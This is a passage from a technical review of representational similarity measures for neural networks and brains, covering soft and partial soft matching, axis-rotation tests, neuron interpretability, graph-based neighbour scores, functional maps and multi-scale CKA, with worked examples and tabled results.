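| | Unit 1, first copy | Unit 1, second copy | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original unit 1** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Original unit 2** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Unit 2 has a weight of 1/2, but its counterpart accepts only 1/3, so the remaining 1/6 goes to an unrelated unit.

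Khosla and Williams also define a correlation score, $s_T=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}r_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between units $i$ and $j$. If every tuning curve has mean zero and length 1, the squared distance between two curves is $2-2r_{ij}$. Since the weights in $P$ sum to 1, $d_T^2=2-2s_T$, and the same plan minimizes the distance and maximizes the score. In the example, the score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3, or 0.83. RSA with Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation gives 0.98, because the second copy only stretches the square by a factor of √2. The score can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between zero and one. For example, two one-unit networks with opposite tuning curves score −1.

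The distance is a metric, known in statistics as the 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions, here two sets of equally weighted points. It is symmetric because reversing a plan does not change its root-mean-square distance. It satisfies the triangle inequality because a plan from $X$ to $Z$ and a plan from $Z$ to $Y$ can be combined into a plan from $X$ to $Y$ by sending on the weight that arrives at each point of $Z$. Each portion of weight travels no further than its two legs combined, so the root-mean-square distance of the combined plan is at most the sum of the two separate distances, and the best plan's distance is no larger. The distance is zero exactly when both layers contain the same tuning curves in the same proportions, so a layer that duplicates every unit is at zero distance from the original.

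An efficient solver needs on the order of $n^3\log n$ steps for layers of $n$ units.

### A wide network that resembles everything

Khosla and Williams built three small networks to show a flaw in semi-matching. $X$ and $Y$ have three units each, and no unit of one correlates with any unit of the other. $Z$ has six units, which reproduce the tuning curves of $X$ and $Y$.

| | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z |
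|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-matching score** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Soft matching score** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Semi-matching gives every unit of $X$ a perfect match in $Z$ and does not penalize the three units left over in $Z$. The same is true of $Y$. Both networks therefore score as identical to $Z$, which makes them seem similar to each other although they have nothing in common. A very wide layer will tend to look similar to everything. Matching each unit of the smaller network to a different unit of the larger one has the same flaw and gives the same scores here.

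In soft matching, each unit of $X$ has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in $Z$ can receive only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 has to go to units that $Z$ shares with $Y$, which are uncorrelated with the $X$ unit.

The full square and its two single units have the same structure. Soft matching gives a score of 0.5 between each single unit and the full square, and 0 between the two single units. Linear CKA again gives 0.71 and 0, and RSA, again with Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation, gives 0 and −1. All three measures rank the pairs in the same order, so the example is stronger evidence against semi-matching than for preferring soft matching to RSA.

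*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) computes the score differently. It applies the transport plan to one network's activations and then correlates the result with the other network's units. This mixes a unit's partners before the comparison and can raise the score. For example, predicting $X$ from $Z$ gives 0.71 instead of 0.5 if each unit's surplus weight goes to a single wrong partner. Soft matching scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

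### Leaving some units unpaired

Soft matching requires every unit to have partners, which can give misleading results. With equal widths, it reduces to one-to-one matching, so it produces the same poor pairs when two networks use different numbers of units for a feature. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) therefore uses semi-matching, which lets units of the larger system go unmatched. The paper chooses partners on one set of stimuli and measures their correlations on another to guard against chance pairings.

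Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, relax soft matching by letting the rows of the plan sum to at most $1/N_x$ and the columns to at most $1/N_y$, while the whole plan sums to a chosen fraction $s$. The solver adds dummy units and discards any weight assigned to them. To choose $s$, they minimize the matching objective for a range of values and look for the sharpest bend in the resulting curve. The resulting distance is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality.

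In one simulation, a reference network had 100 units. Model A contained noisy counterparts of all 100 plus 60 units of pure noise. Model B had 100 units, of which 80 had counterparts in the reference. Standard soft matching scored B higher (0.415 to 0.339), while partial matching scored A higher (0.715 to 0.645). Kapoor and colleagues call A the correct answer, which is reasonable if the extra units come from faulty recording channels. If they are real units, ranking B higher is also reasonable, because a smaller share of A corresponds to the reference. Partial matching also brings back the problem with $Z$, because at $s=0.5$ the matched half of the weight has an average correlation of 1 between $X$ and $Z$ and between $Y$ and $Z$.

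Partial matching is easiest to justify for brain data, where some voxels are known to be unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues pooled the voxels of two visual areas, matched them between two people, and counted how often a voxel's partner lay in the corresponding area. Partial matching was more precise than standard soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas, by more than 0.05 for five pairs and by at most 0.01 for the other ten. They write that it also does better than dropping unreliable voxels for most pairs, but their reported results do not support this. With the stricter of two reliability cutoffs, dropping voxels did better for eight pairs, worse for six and equally well for one.

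The choice of $s$ may explain why ten pairs showed little gain. For these pairs, the procedure kept 95% to 99% of the weight, and the paper's appendix lists a value near either end of the range as a sign that the curve has no real bend.

Partial matching also identifies the well-matched units with less computation than the brute-force method, which removes one unit at a time and solves the whole problem again after every removal. In two ResNet-18 image networks, a single partial matching selected subsets that aligned almost as well as those found by brute force. Kapoor and colleagues then generated the image that most excites each unit. These images were nearly identical across the two networks for the best-matched 10% of units and visibly different for the worst-matched 10%.

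### Rotating the axes

Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether training leads networks to the same axes or only to the same geometry. Rotating one network's axes should lower the matching score if training favours particular axes, but should not change it on average if the two networks' axes are unrelated. In the second case, the original axes match no better than randomly chosen ones. RSA with Euclidean distance, CKA and Procrustes distance cannot distinguish these cases because rotation does not change their values.

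The test applies a random rotation matrix $Q$ gradually, as $XQ^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. In two dimensions, if $Q$ rotates by 40 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ rotates by 20. When the square is compared with rotated copies of itself, the soft matching score is 0.97 at 15 degrees, 0.87 at 30 and 0.71 at 45, while the RSA score stays at 1.

Khosla and Williams ran the test on early and late layers of three pairs of image classifiers:

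- two ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts
- a ResNet20 and a VGG16, which have different architectures
- a network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes

In every case the score fell gradually as the rotation increased. Only the comparison between architectures needed soft matching, because its layers differ in width.

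This is good evidence against the view that only geometry recurs, but it shows only that the trained axes match better than random ones. A few near-perfect pairs among many unrelated units would also produce a falling curve, and the unit-by-unit results from AlexNet and from large language models suggest something like this. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on the best-matched units of two ResNet-18 networks and found that rotation lowered the score at every matched fraction and in every convolutional layer. Testing only the worst-matched units would better show how far the effect extends.

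### Why training might favour particular axes

Nonlinearities such as ReLU act on each unit separately, and so along the axes. Khosla and Williams argue that the usual case for ignoring the axes does not account for this. That case is that the next layer can undo a rotation, like any other invertible linear transformation.

Suppose the square's coordinates are the summed inputs to two ReLU units. ReLU maps stimuli c (−1, 0) and d (0, −1) to (0, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both. After the 45-degree rotation, ReLU still maps c to (0, 0) but maps d to (0.71, 0), and all four stimuli remain distinct. The original and rotated inputs have identical RDMs and an RSA score of 1, but their ReLU outputs carry different information.

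The layer after a ReLU layer could use a rotated version of its activations equally well, but the ReLU layer generally cannot produce that version, because rotation would make some activations negative and ReLU outputs are never negative. A ReLU layer can freely reorder its units or multiply a unit by a positive number, and the soft matching correlation score ignores exactly these changes. The score therefore seems better suited to ReLU layers when the question is what training could equally well have produced. Rotation-invariant measures are still appropriate for studying what the next layer can read out.

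Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether these axes help performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 and added a training objective that either raised or lowered one layer's soft matching score with a reference network. For every layer, networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than networks pushed away from it, and the accuracy gap was wider in deeper layers.

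However, soft matching responds to geometry as well as axes. A network pushed away from the reference may lose useful features, and one pushed towards it may copy features the reference has already learned. Training a network towards a rotated copy of the reference would separate these effects from the benefit of the axes themselves. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, 2025) report other benefits, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and find consistent axes between people as well as between networks.

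The argument from ReLU does not apply to a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because no such nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one by one. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, cite earlier evidence that the residual stream has no privileged axes. Its units may therefore have no counterparts in another network's residual stream, even if the two streams carry the same information.

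### The neurons of language models

Each transformer layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units, usually called neurons, pass through a nonlinearity. Until recently, most researchers considered neurons a poor basis for explaining a model because many neurons respond to several unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons represents unrelated features with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which express activations in terms of a larger set of learned features.

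Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. In October 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples attributed to it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had an easily understood function. After the network was retrained with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and data, 99% to 100% of them did.

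For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about individual neurons in the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and accept that some mix unrelated functions. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised a larger Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

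*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons write to the residual stream rather than what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about the password cracker John the Ripper. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

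Other studies provide contrary evidence. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. As models in the Gemma 3 family grow, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that, in AlexNet, principal components of the activations are a better basis for explanation than neurons.

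All of this concerns the axes within one network. A neuron can have a clear function that no single neuron performs in any other network, so interpretable neurons do not imply a high soft matching score. But the 2026 work weakens one explanation of the matching results. Dravid and colleagues found that the shared fraction of units shrinks as models grow, and suggested that the unshared units carry mixtures of features. If about 90% of neuron halves have one main function, mixtures cannot account for most of the unshared units. Different training runs may instead divide the same concepts at different places. Cammarata notes that small networks have one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks have several specific ones. A direct test would be to match the neurons of two separately trained copies of one large model and then examine what the unmatched neurons do.

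### Models and visual cortex

Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with fMRI data from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had each viewed the same 1,000 images three times. The models, all trained to categorise objects, were two convolutional networks (AlexNet and ResNet50), a vision transformer, and a hybrid that feeds ResNet50 features into a transformer. Khosla and Williams compared each model's second-to-last representation with three pathways of the visual cortex: the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, and the dorsal and lateral streams, which neuroscientists associate more with action and social perception.

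Linear regression, fitted on 70% of the images and tested on 20%, ranked the models similarly in all three streams and barely separated them. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks were closer to the ventral stream than the transformers were, and all the models fitted the ventral stream better than the other two. Khosla and Williams point out that this agrees with what neuroscientists would expect of models trained to recognise objects.

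The difference between streams is the more convincing result, since it holds within each model. The advantage of convolutional networks may have another explanation. A vision transformer's second-to-last representation comes from its residual stream, and if the axes there are arbitrary, its units will match voxels poorly regardless of the information they carry. Regression would not show this deficit, because it can undo a rotation. A voxel also pools the activity of many neurons, so a good match between a voxel and a unit is weak evidence about the tuning of single neurons in the brain.

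### Matching units and layers together

Comparisons of whole networks usually pair each layer of one network with the most similar layer of the other. As with semi-matching between units, several layers can be paired with the same layer while others are left out, and the result depends on which network is matched to the other. Shah and Khosla's multi-level optimal transport addresses this by applying soft matching to layers as well as units.

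The method first solves a soft matching problem for every pair of layers, using correlation distance. This gives a table of costs $C_{\ell m}$, with one row per layer of the first network and one column per layer of the second. A second transport problem then finds the plan $P$ between layers that minimises $\sum_{\ell,m}P_{\ell m}C_{\ell m}$, where each row of $P$ sums to $1/L$ and each column to $1/M$ for networks of $L$ and $M$ layers. If the depths are equal, each layer gets one partner. If one network is twice as deep, each layer of the shallower network has enough weight to cover two layers of the deeper one.

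To score the result, Shah and Khosla reconstruct each layer from its partners and correlate the reconstruction with the real activations on stimuli they had held out. The table gives the range of scores across pairs, and compares them with the usual method of choosing the best single layer:

| Systems compared | Pairs | Multi-level transport | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Llama and Qwen) | 6 | 0.383–0.558 | 0.346–0.524 |
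| Visual cortex of four people | 6 | 0.197–0.244 | 0.199–0.245 |
| Vision transformers | 10 | 0.149–0.588 | 0.180–0.624 |
| Vision transformers, rotation allowed | 10 | 0.580–0.850 | 0.283–0.596 |

For language models, multi-level transport did better for all six pairs. Most of that gain does not seem to come from finding the right layers. When Shah and Khosla shuffled the layer assignments at random, the scores fell by only 0.009 to 0.048, and the shuffled version still beat the best single layer for four of the six pairs. Mixing several layers in a reconstruction may average out some of each layer's peculiarities.

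The layer plans are more informative. In language models, early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, although the method does not favor this order. In the brain data, where seven visual regions took the place of layers, the method paired each region with the same region in another person. Choosing the best match for each region separately scored slightly higher but did not recover these pairs, and neither did a region-by-region search with RSA or linear regression.

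On vision transformers, multi-level transport without rotation beat the single-layer method for only five of the ten pairs. For two sizes of the ViT-MAE model, it scored 0.149, while the single-layer method scored 0.417. Shah and Khosla then added a learned rotation for each pair of layers, alternating between finding the best rotation and the best transport plan. This raised the score for the ViT-MAE pair to 0.788, and the rotated version beat the single-layer method for all ten pairs. Since they computed the scores on held-out images, the extra freedom alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The gain fits the view that these layers share geometry but not axes, although a score that allows rotation no longer shows whether individual units correspond. The rotated version required too much computation for language models, so it is still unknown how axes affect their scores.

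The same construction can compare training runs. Shah and Khosla treated 154 saved stages of a small language model, Pythia-14M, as a third level and compared two runs from different random starts. The plan paired early stages with early stages and late with late, whereas matching each stage separately showed no clear pattern. Each added level multiplies the number of soft matching problems, and for two networks with $L$ layers of $n$ units each, the computation already grows as $L^2n^3\log n$.

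## Reducing the similarity matrix to a neighbour graph

Unit matching compares units, whereas RSA and CKA compare complete graphs of stimuli. Most edges in these graphs join stimuli that are barely related. In *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) argued that such edges add noise and proposed Graph-Based Similarity (GBS), which keeps only the strongest edges. Simpler scores that count shared neighbours are more common today, but GBS shows how those scores relate to CKA.

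### From CKA to a sparse graph

Linear CKA takes each network's matrix of inner products between stimuli, $K=XX^{\top}$, then centres the two matrices and compares them. Chen and colleagues treat each matrix as the edge weights of a graph, so that CKA, like RSA, compares two graphs edge by edge.

They describe centring as subtracting a constant from every entry, which would leave the graph essentially unchanged. In fact, centring subtracts the mean of each row and each column and adds back the overall mean:

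$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\bar K_{i\cdot}-\bar K_{\cdot j}+\bar K.$$

Centring removes different amounts from different edges, so it can change which edges are strongest. Suppose all of unit 1's activations in the square rise by 2, which moves a to (3, 0), b to (2, 1), c to (1, 0) and d to (2, −1). The inner products of b with a, c and d are now 6, 2 and 3, so c seems least related to b. After centring they are 0, 0 and −1, as in the original square, and d, the opposite corner, is least related to b. Pruning before centring can therefore keep a different set of edges than pruning afterwards.

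GBS uses cosines instead of inner products. The cosine between two stimuli is their inner product divided by the lengths of both response vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Each stimulus keeps its edges to the $k$ stimuli with the highest cosines, and the other entries in its row become zero. GBS then takes the cosine between matching rows of the two tables and averages over the $n$ stimuli:

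$$\mathrm{GBS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(A_i,B_i),$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the rows for stimulus $i$. CKA normalises each table as a whole, so stimuli that evoke strong responses count for more. GBS gives every stimulus the same weight.

GBS does not centre the activations, so unlike CKA and RSA with Euclidean distance, it changes when all responses shift by the same vector. In the shifted square, the opposite corners a and c point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and each becomes the other's nearest neighbour. ReLU layers are prone to this problem because their activations are never negative, so their means are positive.

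### Finding the corresponding layer

Chen and colleagues evaluated GBS with a test from Kornblith and colleagues. The test compares two networks that have the same architecture but start from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the measure should give its highest score to the same layer of the other. Chen and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s, ten VGG16s and ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and compared them on 500 images, split equally among the classes. In ResNet18, they counted each block of convolutional layers as one layer.

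GBS identified layers more accurately than linear CKA overall, and the number of neighbours had little effect. Using one neighbour instead of ten lowered accuracy by less than 6%, and keeping every edge lowered it only slightly. Pruning adds little accuracy, so most of GBS's advantage over CKA probably comes from the cosines or from weighting the stimuli equally.

Chen and colleagues also report that pruning improves CKA itself when a cosine or Gaussian kernel replaces the inner product. However, the centring matrix in their formula for pruned CKA divides by the number of edges kept per row instead of the usual number of stimuli. With 500 stimuli and five edges per row, this subtracts 100 times the mean. If their code follows the formula, the result doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

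Using more than 50 images made almost no difference. With only five images, GBS found the right layer more than 61% of the time in VGG16 and more than 84% of the time in ResNet18. Random guessing would succeed about 8% of the time among VGG16's 13 convolutional layers and 12.5% among ResNet18's eight blocks. This suggests that the test is easy, because five images have only ten edges between them, and GBS would prune none of these at the paper's usual setting of five neighbours.

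Passing this test is weak evidence that a measure is good. The test uses only the order of the scores within a pair of networks, so squaring every score would not change the result. It therefore cannot show whether a score of 0.6 indicates the same degree of similarity in two different comparisons. A measure could also pass without capturing much of what the networks have learned. For example, if the average cosine similarity between stimuli rose steadily with depth in every network, comparing that one number would be enough to find the right layer.

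Failing this test is more informative than passing it, since two trained copies should have more in common at the same depth than at different depths. But a measure may still fail because of the preprocessing. CCA failed in Kornblith and colleagues' study, but Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) got better results from it in *Latent Functional Maps* by first averaging each channel over all image positions, which greatly reduces the number of units.

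In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rely on the size of the scores, although the layer test does not support this use. They altered images to fool one VGG16 and fed the same images to other VGG networks. They found that the networks' representations were less similar for the altered images than for the originals, and concluded that such attacks do not transfer by activating the same features. But the similarity may have been lower because altered images lie between classes, where nearest neighbours are less stable.

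### Triangles in stitched networks

A graph also allows measurements on a single network. Chen and colleagues counted triangles, sets of three stimuli that are all connected to one another, and calculated the share that contained only one class. With 50 images from each of ten classes, about 1% of random triples would share a class. In trained networks, the share of same-class triangles rose with depth, as images of the same class moved closer together.

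To relate this share to what a network can do, they used model stitching. A stitched network joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small extra layer. Only the extra layer is trainable, and it learns to make the combined network classify correctly. High accuracy means that the later layers can use the other network's representation after a simple transformation. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

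| Early layers | Later layers | Share of same-class triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | High |
| Untrained | Trained | Low wherever the networks join |
| Trained | Untrained | Rises as the join moves deeper |

In a further experiment, the share rose along with stitching accuracy when one of the networks had trained on more images or for longer.

The triangle count describes one graph and depends on class labels, so it measures how well a network separates the classes. Chen and colleagues conclude that it measures functional similarity, but it doesn't show whether two networks resemble each other, since two networks with equally tight classes can still misclassify different images. RSA can also measure this clustering, without pruning, by correlating the network's RDM with a model RDM that assigns a distance of 0 to same-class pairs and 1 to all other pairs.

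### Counting shared neighbours

GBS becomes simpler if every edge has the same weight. Each row then contains $k$ ones, and the cosine between two rows is the fraction of neighbours they share. The average of this fraction is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN):

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of stimulus $i$ in $X$, excluding $i$ itself. "Mutual" refers to the two representations. A stimulus does not have to be among the nearest neighbours of its own neighbours.

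The k-nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity, one of several neighbour scores that Klabunde and colleagues describe, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of stimuli in either set. If the sets share a fraction $m$ of their neighbours, the intersection has $mk$ members and the union has $2k-mk$, so

$$J=\frac{mk}{2k-mk}=\frac{m}{2-m}.$$

An overlap of one half gives a Jaccard similarity of one third, and an overlap of 10% gives about 5%.

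The formula holds for each stimulus, but not generally for averages over stimuli, so the two scores can rank pairs of networks differently. Suppose half of each stimulus's neighbours are the same in both networks of one pair. The pair's mKNN score is 0.5 and its average Jaccard similarity is 0.33. In another pair, 45% of the stimuli have all the same neighbours in both networks and the rest have none in common, so both scores are 0.45. The first pair is more similar by mKNN, and the second by Jaccard similarity.

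Both scores can drop sharply when cosines change only slightly. Suppose $k=1$ and a stimulus has cosines of 0.9 with p and 0.8 with q in one network, while the other network reverses these values. The stimulus's nearest neighbour changes from p to q, so the overlap is 0. Second-order cosine similarity is less sensitive to such small changes. For each stimulus, it takes all the neighbours found in either network, lists the stimulus's cosines with them in each network, and computes the cosine between the two lists. Here the lists are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9), and the score is 0.99. However, high cosines inflate the score. Even the lists (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) score 0.85, although the stimulus is much closer to p in one network and much closer to q in the other.

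Another option, rank similarity, compares the order of the shared neighbours. It can be high even when the two neighbour sets have very few members in common, so one variant multiplies it by the Jaccard similarity.

### What pruning loses and gains

For 500 stimuli, RSA uses the distances between all 124,750 pairs. A graph with five neighbours per stimulus keeps at most 2,500 of these pairs, or 2%. The discarded pairs carry most of the information about how groups of stimuli are arranged.

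A one-unit layer shown nine stimuli illustrates this. In the first network, the activations form three groups: 0, 1 and 3; 100, 101 and 103; and 300, 301 and 303. The table compares this network with two altered copies. RSA here uses Euclidean distance and Pearson's correlation.

| Change in the copy | mKNN, k = 1 | mKNN, k = 2 | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second and third groups trade places | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
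| The second and third stimuli in each group trade places | 0 | 1 | above 0.99 |

When whole groups of stimuli trade places, the RSA score falls sharply, but the neighbour graph stays the same. If the groups were cats, dogs and trucks, for example, such a swap would put trucks closer to cats than dogs are. When stimuli trade places within their groups, the RSA score barely changes, although every stimulus gets a new nearest neighbour. mKNN with two neighbours does not detect this change either. The choice of $k$ can therefore affect whether mKNN detects a change, although it hardly mattered in the layer test.

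Pruning makes the comparison more tolerant of distortion than RSA with Spearman's correlation, which depends on the order of all the distances. A neighbour graph depends only on the order of the distances from each stimulus, so these distances can be distorted differently for each stimulus without changing the graph, as long as their order is kept. This helps when a few outlying stimuli would otherwise dominate the comparison.

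However, neighbour scores depend more on the choice of stimuli. Adding near-duplicates of some images leaves the distances between the original images unchanged but can replace many of their neighbours. The overlap expected by chance also varies with $k$ and the number of stimuli, so raw scores from different settings are not directly comparable. A neighbour graph may also split into separate pieces, as in the example with $k=2$, whereas a minimum spanning tree always connects all the stimuli.

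### Relating functions on two graphs

mKNN examines each stimulus's neighbours separately. Latent functional maps, which Fumero and colleagues adapted from a technique for matching three-dimensional shapes, use the structure of the whole neighbour graph. They describe each graph by a few smooth patterns over its stimuli and then work out how the patterns on one graph correspond to those on the other.

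The method joins two stimuli if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, and derives the edge's weight from their distance. Fumero and colleagues typically used 300 neighbours and a few thousand stimuli, so their graphs are much denser than those of GBS. From the edge weights $W$ and each stimulus's total weight, $D$, they compute a rescaled version of the Laplacian that Li and colleagues used to cluster units:

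$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}.$$

As before, eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly along the edges, while those with large eigenvalues change sharply from one stimulus to the next.

With two neighbours per stimulus and equal weights, the square's graph is a ring. Its eigenvectors, up to scale, are:

| Eigenvalue | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
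| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The two middle rows are the tuning curves of the square's two units. The graph contains no coordinates, but its eigenvectors recover the shape of the square.

A function on the graph assigns a number to every stimulus, such as 1 for each dog and 0 for everything else, or the distance to one chosen image. Any function is a weighted sum of the eigenvectors. Fumero and colleagues mostly keep the first 50, which reduces a function to 50 weights. A 50-by-50 matrix $C$ then converts the weights of a function on one graph into those of the corresponding function on the other. They find $C$ by minimising

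$$\lVert CF_X-F_Y\rVert^2+\text{penalties},$$

where the columns of $F_X$ and $F_Y$ hold the weights of functions that should correspond. These can be class labels, or distances to a few stimuli, called anchors, whose pairing is already known. One of the penalties discourages $C$ from relating slow patterns to fast ones.

If the two graphs are identical apart from the order of their nodes, $C$ is orthogonal and $C^{\top}C$ is the identity matrix. The similarity score measures how much of $C^{\top}C$ lies on its diagonal:

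$$s=1-\frac{\lVert\mathrm{off}(C^{\top}C)\rVert^2}{\lVert C^{\top}C\rVert^2},$$

where "off" sets the diagonal entries to zero.

This score has a weakness that resembles the one Kornblith and colleagues proved for measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations. If the pairing of stimuli is known and $C$ keeps all the eigenvectors, $C$ is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal, so the score is 1 for any two graphs. The score can therefore distinguish graphs only because the method drops eigenvectors or fits $C$ imperfectly. $C^{\top}C$ can also be diagonal without being the identity, so if a pattern in one network has no counterpart in the other, its diagonal entry can fall to zero without lowering the score.

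Fumero and colleagues state that the score is a proper distance, but their proof of the triangle inequality assumes that $C$ keeps all the eigenvectors. Maiorca (2026), a co-author of the paper, restates the method in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* but leaves out the claim that the score is a proper distance.

Latent functional maps were slightly more accurate than CKA on the layer test, which used ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a more informative experiment, based on earlier work by Davari and others, Fumero and colleagues took the representation just before the output layer and moved all the images of one class away from the rest, so that a linear classifier could still separate them. CKA fell steadily as the class moved further. The 2024 paper describes the functional-map score as stable, while Maiorca reports more precisely that it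 dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78.

This plateau occurs because the method uses a neighbour graph. Moving the class keeps the edges within it, and once all the nearest neighbours of its images belong to the same class, moving it further has little effect. RSA with Euclidean distance would keep changing, because every distance between the class and the other images changes. The graph's stability is desirable if only the separation of the classes matters. But the graph is stable because it does not encode where the class has moved, and the same insensitivity hid the exchange of groups in the one-unit example. Unlike a single RSA score, the functional map also showed which images had moved, because the leading pattern of $C^{\top}C$ was concentrated on the displaced class.

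The map can also extend a small set of known pairs to all the stimuli. Fumero and colleagues tested this on two collections of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word always comes first. With five known pairs, a rotation fitted after extending the pairs scored 0.99, compared with 0.01 for a rotation fitted directly to the five pairs. With 300 pairs, the direct fit reached 0.97. Scores were much lower for photographs of birds. The functional map scored 0.05 with five pairs and 0.34 with 250, when the direct fit scored 0.33. The map therefore helps most when few pairs are known, but its accuracy depends on how closely the two graphs agree.

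### Random walks over the stimuli

*From Layers to Networks*, by Khandait and Gerken (2026), keeps the whole similarity matrix and turns it into a random walk. A matrix $P$ gives the probability of stepping from each stimulus to every other, and its power $P^t$ gives the probabilities after $t$ steps. In diffusion geometry, the field behind the method, a single step usually reaches only nearby stimuli, so short walks describe local structure and longer ones describe coarser structure.

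Khandait and Gerken build $P$ from the centred similarity matrix:

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+\alpha\tilde K,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\alpha$ is small enough to keep every probability between 0 and $2/n$. For the square, $\alpha=1/4$. A walk that starts at a stays there with probability 1/2, moves to b or d with probability 1/4 each, and never steps directly to c. Centring $P$ removes the constant term, and CKA ignores scale, so comparing two such matrices after one step gives ordinary CKA.

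Multi-scale CKA compares the matrices after $t$ steps. Every row and column of $\tilde K$ sums to zero, so the cross terms vanish when $P$ is multiplied by itself, leaving

$$P^t=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+\alpha^t\tilde K^t.$$

The method is therefore CKA with $\tilde K^t$ in place of $\tilde K$. Raising $\tilde K$ to a higher power widens the gap between its large and small eigenvalues, so longer walks give more weight to the largest principal components. For the square and its copy with unit 1 tripled, the score falls from 0.78 at one step to 0.72 at two. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that their steps are close to uniform over all the stimuli, so even the first step is not confined to a stimulus's neighbourhood, as it would be on a pruned graph.

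Khandait and Gerken also use random walks to compare whole networks. They combine the layers of each network by multiplying the layers' random-walk matrices, a technique called alternating diffusion, whereas Shah and Khosla's multi-level optimal transport pairs the layers of one network with those of the other. With two layers, a walk from $i$ to $j$ is likely if some stimulus is close to $i$ in one layer and close to $j$ in the other. The supporting theory assumes that the layers vary independently once their shared content is fixed. Khandait and Gerken call this an idealisation because each layer is computed from the one before. They combine at most eight layers because products of many matrices approach a uniform matrix.

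They tested both methods on the ReSi benchmark, which checks whether similarity scores follow known differences between networks. The table gives rank correlations between similarity and differences in accuracy, where higher is better. Each value comes from 45 pairs of networks that differ only in their training seed. SST-2 and MNLI are language tasks, and ImageNet100 is an image task.

| Network and task | RSA | CKA | Multi-scale CKA | Alternating-diffusion CKA |
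|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2, SST-2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet100 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| VGG11, ImageNet100 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
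| ViT-B/32, ImageNet100 | −0.12 | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.26 |

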